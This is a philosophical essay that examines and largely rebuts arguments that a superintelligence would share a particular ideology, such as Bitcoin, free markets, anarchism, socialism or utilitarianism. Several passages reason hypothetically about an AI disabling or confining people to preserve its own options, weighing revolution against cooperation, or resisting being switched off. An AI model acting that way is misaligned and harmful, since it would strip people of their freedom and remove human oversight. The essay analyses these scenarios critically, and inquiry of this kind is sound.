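# Would a Superintelligence Share Your Politics? Arguments That Advanced AI Would Adopt a Favoured Ideology

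## The form of the argument and how to take it apart

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes one that would outperform any single person, and whole firms and societies too. People who expect such machines have often asked what one would think of money, markets, the state and morality, and many have concluded that it would agree with them. Advocates of hard money (money whose supply is difficult to increase, such as gold or Bitcoin), free markets, anarchism, socialism and utilitarian ethics have each predicted this. Their predictions contradict one another in places, so they cannot all be right, but the arguments for them share most of their structure.

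In *I Will Fear No Evil* (2015), the economist Robert Murphy argued against the fear that a superintelligent machine would wipe out humanity. Murphy wrote that the best way to keep such a machine friendly was to "make sure it has read David Ricardo", the economist behind the theory of comparative advantage. According to that theory, two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human spends 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI spends 5 joules on a hamburger and 20 on a video. If the human makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. In Murphy's argument, the machine would see that it could gain more by trading with people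 than by killing or enslaving them, and so would reach a good part of Murphy's own politics by reasoning alone.

### The four steps

With the details removed, the general argument runs like this:

1. The favoured ideology is correct.
2. A superintelligence would find out what is correct.
3. It would therefore believe the ideology.
4. It would also act on it.

Authors rarely write down all four steps. Most argue mainly for the ideology, which they were already defending, and cover the other steps in a sentence. But any one step can fail while the others hold.

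The ideology may be wrong, or it may contain claims that cannot be correct in the sense the argument needs. Ideologies make moral claims, and a mind very unlike ours could discover those only if moral realism holds, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If moral realism is false, a machine could master all of Murphy's economics and still find no moral truth about property, because none would exist.

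Even if the ideology is correct, including its moral claims, a superintelligence might not discover that. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that humans understand right and wrong imperfectly and that "a superintelligence could understand these things better", which is a weaker claim than that it would. *Against Coercion* (2026) allows only a "decent chance" that humans and AIs would agree even if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, because what those truths are and how anyone discovers them would remain open questions. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a worse outcome, in which a machine that presupposes moral facts mistakes arbitrary moral claims for facts. For instance, it might adopt the Golden Rule in a world where the Golden Rule is not a moral fact. A superintelligence could also fail to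 answer ordinary factual questions if nobody kept the records needed to answer them.

The step from finding out what is correct to believing the ideology is automatic only if the ideology is correct in every detail, which no real ideology is likely to be. A doctrine can be right in outline and wrong in a dozen places, and a machine that found the errors would drop them. The doctrine's adherents might not recognise what remained, or might reject it. So an author can be mostly right about politics, and right about the machine's ability to discover what is correct, and still be wrong to expect the machine to support their ideology.

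Acting on the belief is a further matter, and here it helps to separate two kinds of goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal; *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes such goals as means or stepping stones. Beliefs about means feed into action easily. A machine that wants more computing power, and learns that trade will bring it more, has a reason to trade. A belief that something is right has no such obvious route into behaviour. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, presses this point against the idea that an AI would spare humanity once it accepted a moral truth to that effect: why would the AI care? One answer is moral internalism, the view that to judge an act right is already to be moved, at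 least somewhat, to do it. Häggström counts internalism as a contested position in its own right, separate from moral realism, so an author who relies on it has taken on a second philosophical debt. *Against Coercion* makes a related observation: nobody can break a physical law, but agents can break moral ones. (The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is the general form of this worry.)

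Four steps that each look plausible can make a weak argument. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of holding, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance. The machine might still adopt the ideology for another reason, such as its developers training it to, but that wouldn't count in the ideology's favour.

### What an ideology contains

People often use "ideology" as an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) separates pejorative uses of the word, which imply distortion or complicity in injustice, from descriptive ones. Schmidtz (2024), in *Ideology*, similarly treats an ideology as a kind of worldview, which becomes a problem when it turns into an echo chamber. The descriptive sense is more useful here. In this sense, an ideology is a set of factual beliefs, preferred policies and basic values about how economic and political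 life should be arranged. Liberals and socialists have ideologies, and so do people who consider their own views common sense.

The encyclopedia's survey also includes the distinctions needed to separate the bundle into its parts. Some theorists distinguish beliefs about how the world is from beliefs about how it ought to be, and some also distinguish how a thing can be done from how it ought to be done. Murphy's post contains claims of each kind.

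Comparative advantage is a factual claim, or at least a theorem that applies when certain factual conditions hold. Murphy's statement that slavery made the average white Southerner poorer in 1859 is also a factual claim. People can argue about such claims with evidence, and Murphy's readers did. One commenter objected that Ricardo's result takes each party's productive capacity as fixed, whereas a machine with access to robotics could build more robots instead of trading with people. A more intelligent mind should be better at settling this kind of disagreement.

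Murphy recommends private property and legal self-ownership as policies that "make more sense than human slavery" because they produce more. That is a reason to adopt them only if you want general prosperity. A machine could agree that the policies serve this goal without having the goal itself.

Murphy also calls slavery immoral, which expresses a basic value. The argument from efficiency neither establishes that value nor depends on it. If slavery had turned out to be efficient, Murphy would presumably still have thought it wrong.

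Basic values include a view about whose interests count, which authors tend to leave unstated because human readers fill it in. Murphy's claim that slavery makes "just about everybody" poorer leaves open who counts as everybody. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants for the sake of argument that a society of AIs might enforce property rights among its members, but points out that humans might get nothing from this, just as the dodo got nothing from human property law. A machine could therefore accept all of Murphy's economics and adopt the institutions Murphy recommends, but exclude people from them. It would share a free-market liberal's factual beliefs and policies without the concern for people's interests that makes those policies attractive to the liberal.

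The same division applies on the left. *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (Guthmann, 2026) proposes handing control of capital to a superintelligence whose goal would be to give people good and roughly equal lives. The machine would choose the means, including whether to use markets, but humans would write the goal into its constitution because Guthmann doesn't count on the machine discovering it. Murphy and Guthmann might well accept the same forecast about which institutions produce the most and still disagree about politics.

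### Four things the machine might do

Authors who say that a superintelligence would "be" a libertarian or a socialist, or would "choose" Bitcoin, can mean at least four things: that the machine would believe the doctrine, recommend it to humans, use the doctrine's institutions for its own purposes, or impose the doctrine on everyone. People shift from one meaning to another, often within a paragraph, but each claim needs its own support.

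If the argument holds through its third step, it shows that a superintelligence would believe the favoured ideology. Showing that it would also recommend the ideology takes further argument, because a machine may keep its opinions to itself. It may also recommend things it doesn't believe, if its developers have trained it to or if it has something to gain. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* goes further and suggests that a superintelligence might work out how to motivate people to act rightly. That is a claim about influence over people, and a machine could influence them on behalf of a false doctrine as easily as a true one.

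Using an institution requires much less, and this is where the confusion does the most damage. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, argues in *Massa* (2023) that Bitcoin is "the logical currency choice for any AI". Hayes imagines a program, PoetAI, that sells poems and must pay continuously for data, chips and electricity. It needs a payment system that never closes and that nobody can shut it out of, and a currency that keeps its value relative to electricity. Whether or not the argument works, PoetAI could follow all of it without having an opinion about central banks. Its choice of Bitcoin would be an instrumental goal and would give human savers no reason to think that the economics of hard money is true for them.

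The gap is wider still in *The case for AI property rights*, where Guive Assadi considers a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If there are many AIs and none can seize everything alone, the machine would work out whether revolution or participation yields more paperclips. It might decide to respect property, but that wouldn't make it a liberal. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also argue from incentives when they propose that the law let AIs make contracts and hold property. In their game-theoretic models, current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. Their proposal is meant to make peace the better option, and it doesn't require the two sides to share a political philosophy.

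To impose a doctrine, the machine would need the power to override people and a final goal that covers how other people live. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the hope that AIs using their own moral judgment would gradually move the world to a post-scarcity economy, and notes that most scenarios where this works involve an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent being would find. They also require AI companies to let the machines use their own judgment, which is unlikely, according to the essay. Some doctrines, such as anarchism, rule out being imposed by force, so a machine that forced anarchism on the population would no longer be an anarchist.

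Murphy uses moral language, but the argument is that the machine would trade because trade is useful to it. This makes the argument stronger than most, since it doesn't depend on any claim about moral truth, but it also means the machine would behave well only as long as trade remained useful.

### The substitution test

A quick way to test any of these arguments is to replace its ideology with a rival that contradicts it. The argument fails if it reads equally well after the swap.

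The idea is old. In the eleventh century Anselm argued that God must exist, because God is the greatest conceivable being and it is greater to exist than not to. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, analysed replies of this type as arguments about arguments, which claim that two pieces of reasoning share a deep structure and so are good or bad together. Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, examined the case where the parallel exposes a hidden flaw. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Proving Too Much*, recommends the technique to a general audience. All of these rely on a parallel that is visibly bad, which would be a problem in politics because people disagree about which conclusions are absurd. The substitution test only requires that the two ideologies contradict each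 other, so that at most one of them is correct, and nobody has to settle which.

An invented but typical sentence might read, "A superintelligence will see through the propaganda and recognise that only free exchange respects human dignity." Replacing "free exchange" with "common ownership" requires no other change. Murphy's argument is harder to adapt. "Make sure it has read Karl Marx" is just as good a slogan, but the arithmetic of hamburgers and cat videos doesn't support common ownership, so a socialist would have to supply and defend a different mechanism.

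A subtler case is *No, no, no. What if we're not doomed that way?* (2019), by the anarchist writer William Gillis. Gillis argues that a mind able to outdo humans at science must be able to survive radical changes in its picture of the world, that it could not shield its values from those changes, and that minds might therefore converge on certain values in the long run. A free-marketeer or a utilitarian could accept all of this. Gillis admits that which values these would be is an open question, which seems right, because nothing in this mechanism favours anarchism over its competitors.

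When an argument fails, its steps about discovery and action support both sides equally, and the two conclusions differ only because of the opening assumption that the author's ideology is correct. If the other steps hold, readers who already accept that assumption learn what to expect of the machine, but doubters get no new reason to accept it. They may also start to wonder whether the author is projecting, using personal convictions as a guide to another mind.

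A pass means that the argument contains something particular to its ideology that people can check, though it may turn out to be wrong. Murphy's mechanism passes, but the commenter's objection about robots might still refute it.

Failing the test also does not show that the ideology is false. Gaunilo's island objection left open whether God exists, and Gaunilo, who was a monk, had no doubt that he does. An argument that fails the test could even be sound, if its ideology is correct and the remaining steps hold, but nobody could tell this from the argument. For example, the claim that a superintelligence would see that slavery is wrong fails because a slaveholder in 1859 could have changed one word and asserted the opposite with equal confidence, but this failure does not support the slaveholder's view.

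## The cases for hard money, free markets, anarchism and socialism

Anyone who predicts a machine's politics has to say where its goals would come from. Arthur Hayes, writing about Bitcoin, assumes the machine would want to survive and do its job. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, derives its goals from the nature of intelligence. The anarchist William Gillis thinks the goals would drift as the machine learned more about the world. J. Posadas, an Argentine Trotskyist writing in 1968 about visitors from space, inferred what they wanted from how they behaved and what they had built.

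### Hard money

Hayes presents the case as a series of questions an AI would ask before choosing gold, Bitcoin or fiat money as a currency. A state issues fiat money and does not redeem it for any commodity.

The AI would check whether anyone could block its payments. Gold has to be stored in a vault, so a digital claim on it is only as reliable as the vault's owner. A government can change the rules of its currency whenever it likes, and payment companies such as PayPal, which depend on banks, routinely block customers they disapprove of. Bitcoin has no issuer, and its rules change only with the agreement of an overwhelming majority of miners, the people whose computers process transactions and create new coins.

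The AI would also care about scarcity. Governments can create fiat money without limit at almost no cost, and asteroid mining may one day greatly increase the supply of gold, but the Bitcoin network will never issue more than 21 million coins. The AI's savings should keep buying the same amount of electricity, which it needs as people need food. Hayes thinks Bitcoin does this best because miners must consume electricity to produce it. Finally, a well-maintained AI could outlast every government on Earth, so it should avoid money that humans have to administer. Gold and Bitcoin are equal on this point, since robots could mine both.

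This argument relies on only parts of the four-step chain. The machine has to find out which money serves it best, and it will act on what it finds because it wants to survive.

The link to electricity is the weakest part of Hayes's argument. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining puzzles about every two weeks, so it releases new coins on a nearly fixed schedule however much power miners use. If the price of a coin doubles, the higher profit draws in more computers, and the puzzles get harder until each coin takes roughly twice as much electricity to mine. If the price halves, miners switch computers off and each coin takes less. The cost of mining therefore mostly follows the price, but Hayes's argument depends on the price following the cost. An AI that saved Bitcoin for next year's power bill couldn't be sure how many kilowatt-hours it would buy.

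Hayes could give up this link and rely on the cap alone. If AIs want more and more Bitcoin and the supply cannot exceed 21 million coins, each coin's purchasing power should rise. That may happen, but it depends on other buyers' demand, which can shift to other assets. According to The Defiant's *Arthur Hayes Says Bitcoin Cannot Rally Until the AI Bubble Bursts*, Hayes now argues that this has happened with human buyers, because $1.5 trillion of borrowing for AI has absorbed the money Bitcoin needed to rise.

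A more practical objection is that AI agents can already pay with stablecoins, digital tokens built to hold the value of another currency, usually the US dollar. Even Balez, who works at the Bitcoin software company Spiral, concedes in *The Best Money For Agents* that stablecoins suit agents well at present. They cross borders, avoid Bitcoin's price swings and, for now, don't require proof of identity.

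Balez replies that the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze it, and that issuers regularly do. Stablecoin payments are also public. The record of Balez's own agent showed a deposit of $5.11, $0.02 spent on a flight search and $0.007 on a search for clay tennis courts in Vancouver. Given only the public record, ChatGPT worked out which company had received the first payment and made a confident guess about the second. Balez prefers the Lightning Network, a system for making small Bitcoin payments quickly and more privately. Nobody can freeze a coin on it if the owner holds the keys.

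This is a good reply about payment networks, and a machine that expected trouble with the authorities should take it seriously. It is a much weaker argument for hard money. Balez also describes a customer who pays a shop from a dollar balance, with the funds crossing the Lightning Network as bitcoin and arriving as dollars. A machine could make payments this way repeatedly without ever holding bitcoin for more than a moment.

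Saving is the more promising use. Thompson (2026), in *BlackRock sees bitcoin as a savings layer for AI agents*, reports that the asset manager BlackRock envisages stablecoins for agents' payments and Bitcoin as a possible long-term store of value, though without forecasting that agents will adopt either soon. (The Bitcoin Policy Institute found a similar split when it put monetary tasks to language models, as Blockworks' *Will AIs choose bitcoin?* reports.)

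It is also unclear why AIs would save in Bitcoin when they could write a new currency with the same cap. The usual answer is that money becomes more useful as more people accept it, and Bitcoin has a long head start. But the dollar has a longer one, and *Money will not be revolutionized*, on the economist Nouriel Roubini's website, uses the same network effects to argue that existing currencies will keep their advantage. It calls the stablecoin, "just a digital version of fiat currency", the main advance in crypto so far. If network effects determine which currency AIs use, their intelligence has little to do with the choice. Balez more or less accepts this, arguing that the choice will depend largely on the people behind the agents and on default settings. Balez's article therefore ends with a plan for persuading AI developers to make Bitcoin the default.

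Hayes's argument also fits the modest commercial agents of the near future better than it fits a superintelligence. He says an AI needs a payment system that nobody can censor because it "doesn't have an army, yet", but a superintelligence might be able to protect its own bank account.

None of this addresses the more ambitious claim that a wise mind would see that fiat money is unsound. Maximoon, a small blog about Bitcoin and AI, states it in one line: "AI systems optimizing for truth and value will choose Bitcoin." To (2026), in *Crypto Long & Short*, comes closer to an argument, drawing on the economist F. A. Hayek, who thought the market, not the state, should choose what people use as money. According to TodayOnChain's summary, *AI agents choosing denationalized money*, To expects agents that optimise for reliability to avoid stablecoins, because a token tied to the dollar carries a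 risk of state control.

Hayes's essay contains the premises for a better version of the argument. A fiat currency's value depends on its government's credibility, and natural wealth doesn't make a government credible, as Myanmar and Zimbabwe show. No form of government has yet proved permanent. A mind that knew all of monetary history and didn't have to win elections might conclude that trusting governments with money is a mistake. This version relies on the first three steps, which are that hard-money economics is correct, that the machine discovers this, and that the machine believes it.

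But "unsound" can mean two things. It can mean that a currency will lose purchasing power over a century, which is true of most fiat money and which central bankers, who usually aim for a little inflation, would not deny. Or it can mean that states ought not to issue such money. That depends on how much savers' losses matter compared with borrowers' gains, and on whether a flexible money supply helps enough in a slump to justify the risk of abuse. A hard-money advocate can reply that political control always leads to abuse that outweighs any such benefit. This is at least a factual claim, and a superintelligence could probably tell whether it is true, but nobody can cite its conclusion in advance.

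### Free markets and liberty

Murphy's machine traded with people because it benefited from trade. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, Wissner-Gross makes a more general claim. He suggests that much intelligent behaviour may come from a drive to maximise future freedom of action. A robot that picks up a tool, for instance, can reach more possible futures than it could without one.

Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer had earlier expressed this idea mathematically. In their model, a force F = T∇S pushes a system towards states that leave more possible futures open. S is the "causal path entropy", roughly a measure of how many paths the system could follow within a set time, and T sets the strength of the force.

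Wissner-Gross's essay gives three reasons why such a machine would treat people well. Understanding human feelings would help it reach goals that require human cooperation. Destructive acts are hard to reverse, so they reduce its future options. And even a selfish machine might be kind to weaker minds because it thinks this makes it more likely that it lives in a universe where stronger minds are kind to it.

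Wissner-Gross does not need to assume that any ideology is correct, or that the machine would discover one. He treats the drive for freedom as part of intelligence, so an intelligent machine would by definition act on it rather than merely believe in it. But "freedom" here means having options, which is quite different from what a liberal means by liberty, since a dictator has plenty of options.

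The machine might maximise its own freedom rather than everyone's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it could do 100 things if nobody interfered, that people block 30 of them, and that their cooperation makes another 20 possible. The machine has 90 options if it leaves people free and 100 if it disables them. With 20 blocked and 30 added, it would have 110 and should leave people alone. But as a machine became more capable, it would presumably gain less from human help, while people's ability to switch it off would still greatly restrict it. The point about irreversible acts doesn't rule out disabling people, because a machine can confine them without killing them and release them later if they turn out to be useful. Cooperation doesn't require the machine to care about people either, because it only has to understand their feelings, as confidence tricksters do.

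Wissner-Gross seems to recognise that self-interest would not reliably make a machine kind, since the essay recommends that, for safety, designers consider building machines to maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of the machines' own. The essay also describes wealth as a measure of freedom and says that financial markets tend to move wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. If so, a machine can take freedom from people entirely through voluntary trades.

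The argument about stronger minds is the best reply available, since it applies even to a machine that needs nothing from us. But it works only if the machine treats its own conduct as evidence about how others behave, and many decision theorists reject that kind of reasoning. Wissner-Gross compares the machine to supporters of animal rights, who have drawn a similar conclusion about animals. Most humans have not, although they are just as able to follow the argument. Even a machine that accepted the argument would only have a reason to treat people well, and it could do that while running their lives, as a good owner does with a dog.

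No libertarian or economist of the Austrian school, the free-market tradition of Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, appears to have argued explicitly that a superintelligence would become a libertarian. The nearest argument is Hans-Hermann Hoppe's, which holds that anyone who disputes a person's property right in their own body contradicts themselves, because arguing already presupposes that right. *A Reply to the Current Critiques Formulated Against Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics* defends this reasoning and concludes that only a libertarian ethics based on self-ownership can be justified. *Limited Self-Ownership* (2021) recounts that the economist Murray Rothbard called Hoppe's argument "a dazzling breakthrough for political philosophy", but rejects the argument itself.

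If Hoppe were right, his conclusion would apply to a machine too as soon as it started to argue, whatever the machine needed. No one has proposed a more direct route from reasoning to libertarianism. But a slave can argue with a master, because arguing requires only the use of one's mind and mouth while the argument lasts. That is much less than permanent ownership of one's body, and less still than ownership of land or factories. A defender can answer that anyone who argues sincerely must treat the listener as free to disagree, not just as temporarily able to speak. That is plausible, but the machine could still stop arguing and give orders instead without contradicting itself.

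Other writers with libertarian or liberal views don't count on AI agreeing with them. Caplan (2016), a libertarian economist, accepts that AIs are not "automatically nice". International Man's *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Us All. Unless…* argues that developers should learn libertarian ethics and teach it to their machines, because machines taught by people with bad ethics would be dangerous. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends free markets, with democratic governments correcting their failures, as the way to manage the far future. Its argument for these institutions hardly depends on whether an AI would agree with them.

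### Anarchism

Gillis's 2018 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attacks the assumption that a mind's values are independent of its ability to understand the world. Gillis's earlier essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), gives the fuller argument, which starts from a real technical problem. An ontological crisis occurs when a mind discovers that the world doesn't contain the things its goals refer to. In 1780, for example, chemists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. A machine built then to collect as much caloric as possible would have to decide what its goal meant once it learned that heat is the motion of particles and no such fluid exists.

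People go through such crises fairly often and mostly survive them. Gillis thinks this is because a person doesn't have a single fixed set of goals. The self that gets coffee in the morning differs a little from the self that walks around campus in the evening, and each works through the crisis separately. Some of these partial selves cope better than others, and the results merge. People also simulate one another and retain parts of the people they simulate. Gillis calls this blurring of the self empathy and considers it a large part of what makes humans intelligent.

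If no other design can survive an ontological crisis, then any machine able to do pioneering science will have loose goals as well. Its instrumental goals could become final ones, and its values would drift towards whatever exerts the strongest pull. Gillis suggests this could be the drive to maximise options that Wissner-Gross and Freer described. A paperclip maximiser able to do the science needed to overpower us would therefore stop caring about paperclips.

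A machine that wanted to outwit people would have to model them in detail. Gillis argues in the review that this would change the machine, because empathy can be "a virus" that complicates its picture of the world and slightly alters its values. Its sense of self would begin to spread into the society around it.

Gillis never says that a superintelligence would be an anarchist, so the argument from there to anarchism is partly a reconstruction. A mind that partly identifies with others, and wants to keep options open, has a reason to value other people's agency as well as its own. It would also find that domination works badly. Gillis argues that people are too complex for any ruler to predict fully, so even "a superintelligent Stalin" could not allocate resources to satisfy billions of them (economists still dispute how far this limits planning). Those who seek control as a means also come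 to want it as an end. A mind that accepted all this would want a society without rulers.

In the review, Gillis draws that political conclusion for humans, recommending an open society with "nothing like governments" that a dangerous AI could take over, in which many independent people and machines could detect and resist an attempt to seize power. One can accept this advice and still expect the AI to be a tyrant, and the advice is most useful if the AI would be one.

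Gillis tries to close the gap between what a machine believes and what it does by arguing that a capable mind can't keep its values separate from its discoveries. Gillis also changes the first of the four steps by treating ethics as the study of what we would want if we thought about it hard enough. On this view, if minds did converge on anarchism, their convergence would be what made anarchism right.

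The main difficulty is that most goals still make sense after a scientific revolution. Quantum mechanics changed physicists' account of what a paperclip is made of, but people could still identify paperclips. A machine whose goals concerned ordinary objects might go through many revolutions without having to reinterpret anything important. Modelling a mind also does not always mean adopting its values. A poker player can predict an opponent very well without wanting the opponent to win.

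Gillis answers the poker example by arguing that human brains and artificial neural networks don't store values and models separately, so a mind that models others constantly and deeply may not be able to keep those models apart from its own values. This is a fair point, since the leading AI systems are neural networks, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from humans, who inherited their capacity for empathy from social ancestors. Gillis suggests that people with a more rigid sense of self cope worse with changes in worldview, but gives no data for this.

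Even if the empathy appeared, it might not lead to anarchism, since loving parents stop their children from doing many things. A blurred self also fits poorly with a politics of individual autonomy, because a mind that doesn't clearly distinguish itself from others may not see why it should ask their permission. Gillis partly acknowledges this in the earlier essay, which finds "a small small small hope" that an AI would see value in absorbing or conversing with human minds and not merely use human bodies for parts. Gillis also admits that the argument doesn't rule out large classes of dangerous AI. A machine might stop pursuing paperclips and drift towards a goal just as alien.

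### Socialism

The socialist version is older than the others and began with extraterrestrials rather than machines. Supercluster traces it to remarks that Posadas made during a break at a world congress of his communist organisation, where some members wanted to discuss UFOs. The remarks became a pamphlet, *Flying saucers, the process of matter and energy, science* (Posadas, 1968), which argued that if visitors from other planets existed, they must have a better form of social organisation than ours.

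Posadas's case rests partly on science. He argues that researchers depend on whoever pays for their equipment, so under capitalism they study what brings profit, while in the Soviet bloc bureaucrats restricted them in other ways. Private property also makes people timid, in his view, because they stop being curious once they have satisfied their own interests. He thinks this is why human physics is still in its infancy. Visitors who could travel between stars would have mastered the energy in matter to a degree that no class society could reach, so he concludes that they must have left class divisions behind.

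Posadas also points to the visitors' behaviour. On Earth, peoples with better weapons usually invaded their neighbours, which Posadas attributes to class society. Yet witnesses said the visitors only observed them and left them feeling calm. Posadas concludes that beings with no wish to conquer must come from a society with no need for war, and therefore proposes asking them to help abolish poverty and capitalism.

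Posadas was more careful than his reputation suggests. He repeats the phrase "if they exist" throughout the pamphlet and calls most reports of flying saucers fantasies. He describes the visitors' society as one without war or class struggle but doesn't name its political system. Few writers who argue that a superior mind would share their doctrine allow that it might improve on it, but Posadas predicts that humanity will develop something better than Marxism, and that it will keep the dialectic (Marxism's method of explaining change through conflict) as one part.

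Posadas's argument differs from the four-step chain because the visitors already live under something like socialism, rather than studying politics and concluding that it is correct. According to the argument, they could never have built their ships otherwise. It depends on the claim that class society prevents science from advancing beyond a certain point.

The United States weakened that claim just over a year later by landing people on the Moon. Posadas could have replied that a government programme paid for the landing, and that the Moon is a very short trip compared with travel between stars. But the argument has a worse problem when applied to AI, because profit-seeking companies are building the most capable systems. If we inferred a superintelligence's social origins from its abilities, as Posadas did with the visitors, we would get the origins wrong.

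A defender might do better to drop the claim about science and appeal to survival. A civilisation that controls enormous amounts of energy and still fights wars will probably destroy itself, so any that last long enough to visit us are likely to be peaceful. This is a respectable argument, but it supports peace, not socialism. A world government or an empire that had defeated all its rivals would also survive. The argument also barely applies to a new superintelligence, which wouldn't have had to survive anything yet.

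Present-day socialists seldom claim that an AI would share their views. The law professor Feng Xiang, quoted in Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor* (2018), argues that AI could make communism achievable by freeing most people from drudgery, provided that it is "bound to serve society instead of private capitalists". Kaul (2025), in *AI will bring the world back to socialism by 2045*, expects AI to revive socialism by making production so abundant that scarcity no longer shapes the debate. Both describe how AI would affect human society, whatever opinions the AI had, if any. Guthmann proposes that people write the socialist goal into the machine's constitution. The argument that a well-aligned language model must lean left is closer to the older claim that an AI would share socialists' views, but it starts from how developers train the model.

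The nearest modern parallel is a short question on the forum LessWrong, *Is AGI communist*, in which MP asks whether artificial general intelligence might become communist because it would see itself as smart and think that people would be better off if it, rather than markets, allocated resources. On this view, people distrust central planning mainly because they don't trust any central party to make the decisions, and a sufficiently intelligent planner might deserve more trust.

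One reply calls this a "type error", because capitalism and communism are ways of coordinating human labour, and if a single machine ran everything, it would make little difference whether we called it Big Brother or Big Corporation. This goes slightly too far, because who receives what the machine produces would still matter a great deal, and socialists have always cared about that. A machine that trusts itself to plan has a reason to take control of the economy, but MP's suggestion gives it no reason to share the proceeds equally, or to share them with humans at all.

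### Swapping the ideologies

Posadas's argument fails the substitution test most clearly. A free-marketeer could write that only a society with secure property and open trade could become rich and inventive enough to reach the stars, and that the visitors leave us alone because they respect others' property. The witnesses' reports fit this story just as well. MP's suggestion does better, since a machine's confidence in its own planning does favour planning over markets. But a technocrat with no interest in equality could use it unchanged.

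The ambitious claim for hard money fails as worded, because "AI systems optimizing for truth and value will choose well-managed fiat" reads no worse than the original. Hayes's claim about an AI's needs partly passes. A dollar stablecoin is also digital, automated and always available, so those requirements favour neither side. Bitcoin differs in having a supply cap and nobody who can freeze it. A defender of the dollar would have to show that a machine could do without these features, and people can investigate whether it could.

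Philosophers have already used an argument like Hoppe's to support different politics. Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who was Hoppe's teacher, also began from what people must presuppose when they argue, but they arrived at norms of equal participation in discussion. Habermas used these norms to defend democracy, and many social democrats have found them appealing.

Whether a rival can borrow Gillis's argument depends on the rival's politics. If a superintelligent Stalin couldn't run an economy, that counts against central planning, so a state socialist cannot simply reuse the argument. A free-marketeer can, and would go on to defend landlords and shareholders, whom many anarchists regard as another kind of ruler. The empathy in Gillis's account is even easier to borrow, since a socialist would call it solidarity.

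Wissner-Gross and Gillis both think that intelligent minds in general may be drawn to keeping their options open. From there, Wissner-Gross imagines governments licensing advanced AIs and levying progressive "intelligence taxes", while Gillis arrives at a world without governments.

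## The case from moral truth, and whether it leads to utilitarianism

Wissner-Gross and Gillis tried to get a machine's values out of the nature of intelligence. Moral philosophers have an older and more direct route, in which a sufficiently clever mind works out what is right much as it works out which numbers are prime. The version that ends in utilitarianism needs four premises:

1. Moral realism is correct, so there are moral truths to discover.
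2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Having discovered them, it would want to act on them.
4. The truths are utilitarian: the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally.

The last three premises concern discovery, motivation and content. If realism, discovery and motivation all hold, the machine will behave well by whatever the true moral standard is. Only the premise about content makes it a utilitarian. This is philosophically the best argument of its kind, because it doesn't depend on how Bitcoin works or on the machine needing anything from us. On this argument, even a superintelligence that could do whatever it liked would want to treat people well.

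### Whether clear thinking leads to moral truth

The argument that a superintelligence would discover moral truths usually starts from mathematics. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to know many things that can't be learned by observation, such as calculus, or the fact that no bachelor is married. Moral truths, if they exist, are presumably also found by reasoning, and it would be odd for a mind to be superb at every kind of abstract reasoning except one. We shouldn't expect general intelligence to produce a machine that never questions its goal of making paperclips, any more than we should expect it to produce a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, though we can imagine both.

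History may offer some support. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence, since many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose the regime.

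The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness. Building on a false mathematical claim for long enough usually leads to a contradiction, but it is much less clear that this happens with false moral claims.

Michael Smith and Derek Parfit both thought that ideal thinkers would agree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. These reasons would apply to everyone only if all fully rational people ended up wanting the same things. Smith accepted that this convergence was not guaranteed and that without it there would be no such reasons, but he was encouraged by cases like slavery, where argument did eventually produce agreement. Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), claimed that if people knew all the relevant facts, had thought through the arguments and were free of distorting influences, nearly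 all of them would hold similar moral beliefs. His claim was about human beings, and extending it to machines is a further step.

Parfit's most famous example of an irrational goal is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. This man dislikes pain in the ordinary way, even on a Tuesday when he is feeling it, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about the pain, himself or the calendar, but Parfit still thought his preference was irrational. If it is, the goal of turning people into paperclips might be irrational too, and a superintelligence might recognise that it is.

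The philosopher Sharon Street worked out what such a person's life would be like, and Petersen (2016) retells her story in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Street's character, Hortense, books surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself. She might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, for example, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot.

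Hortense is incoherent, and a good planner would fix that. A coherent villain is a harder case for the realist. Petersen reports Allan Gibbard's objection to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. His aim never changes, so he doesn't conflict with his future selves, and more intelligence would only make him better at achieving it. Street, who was defending Future Tuesday Indifference, also described a creature whose psychology changes every seven days so that pain leaves it perfectly calm on Tuesdays. Its preferences would be odd but coherent.

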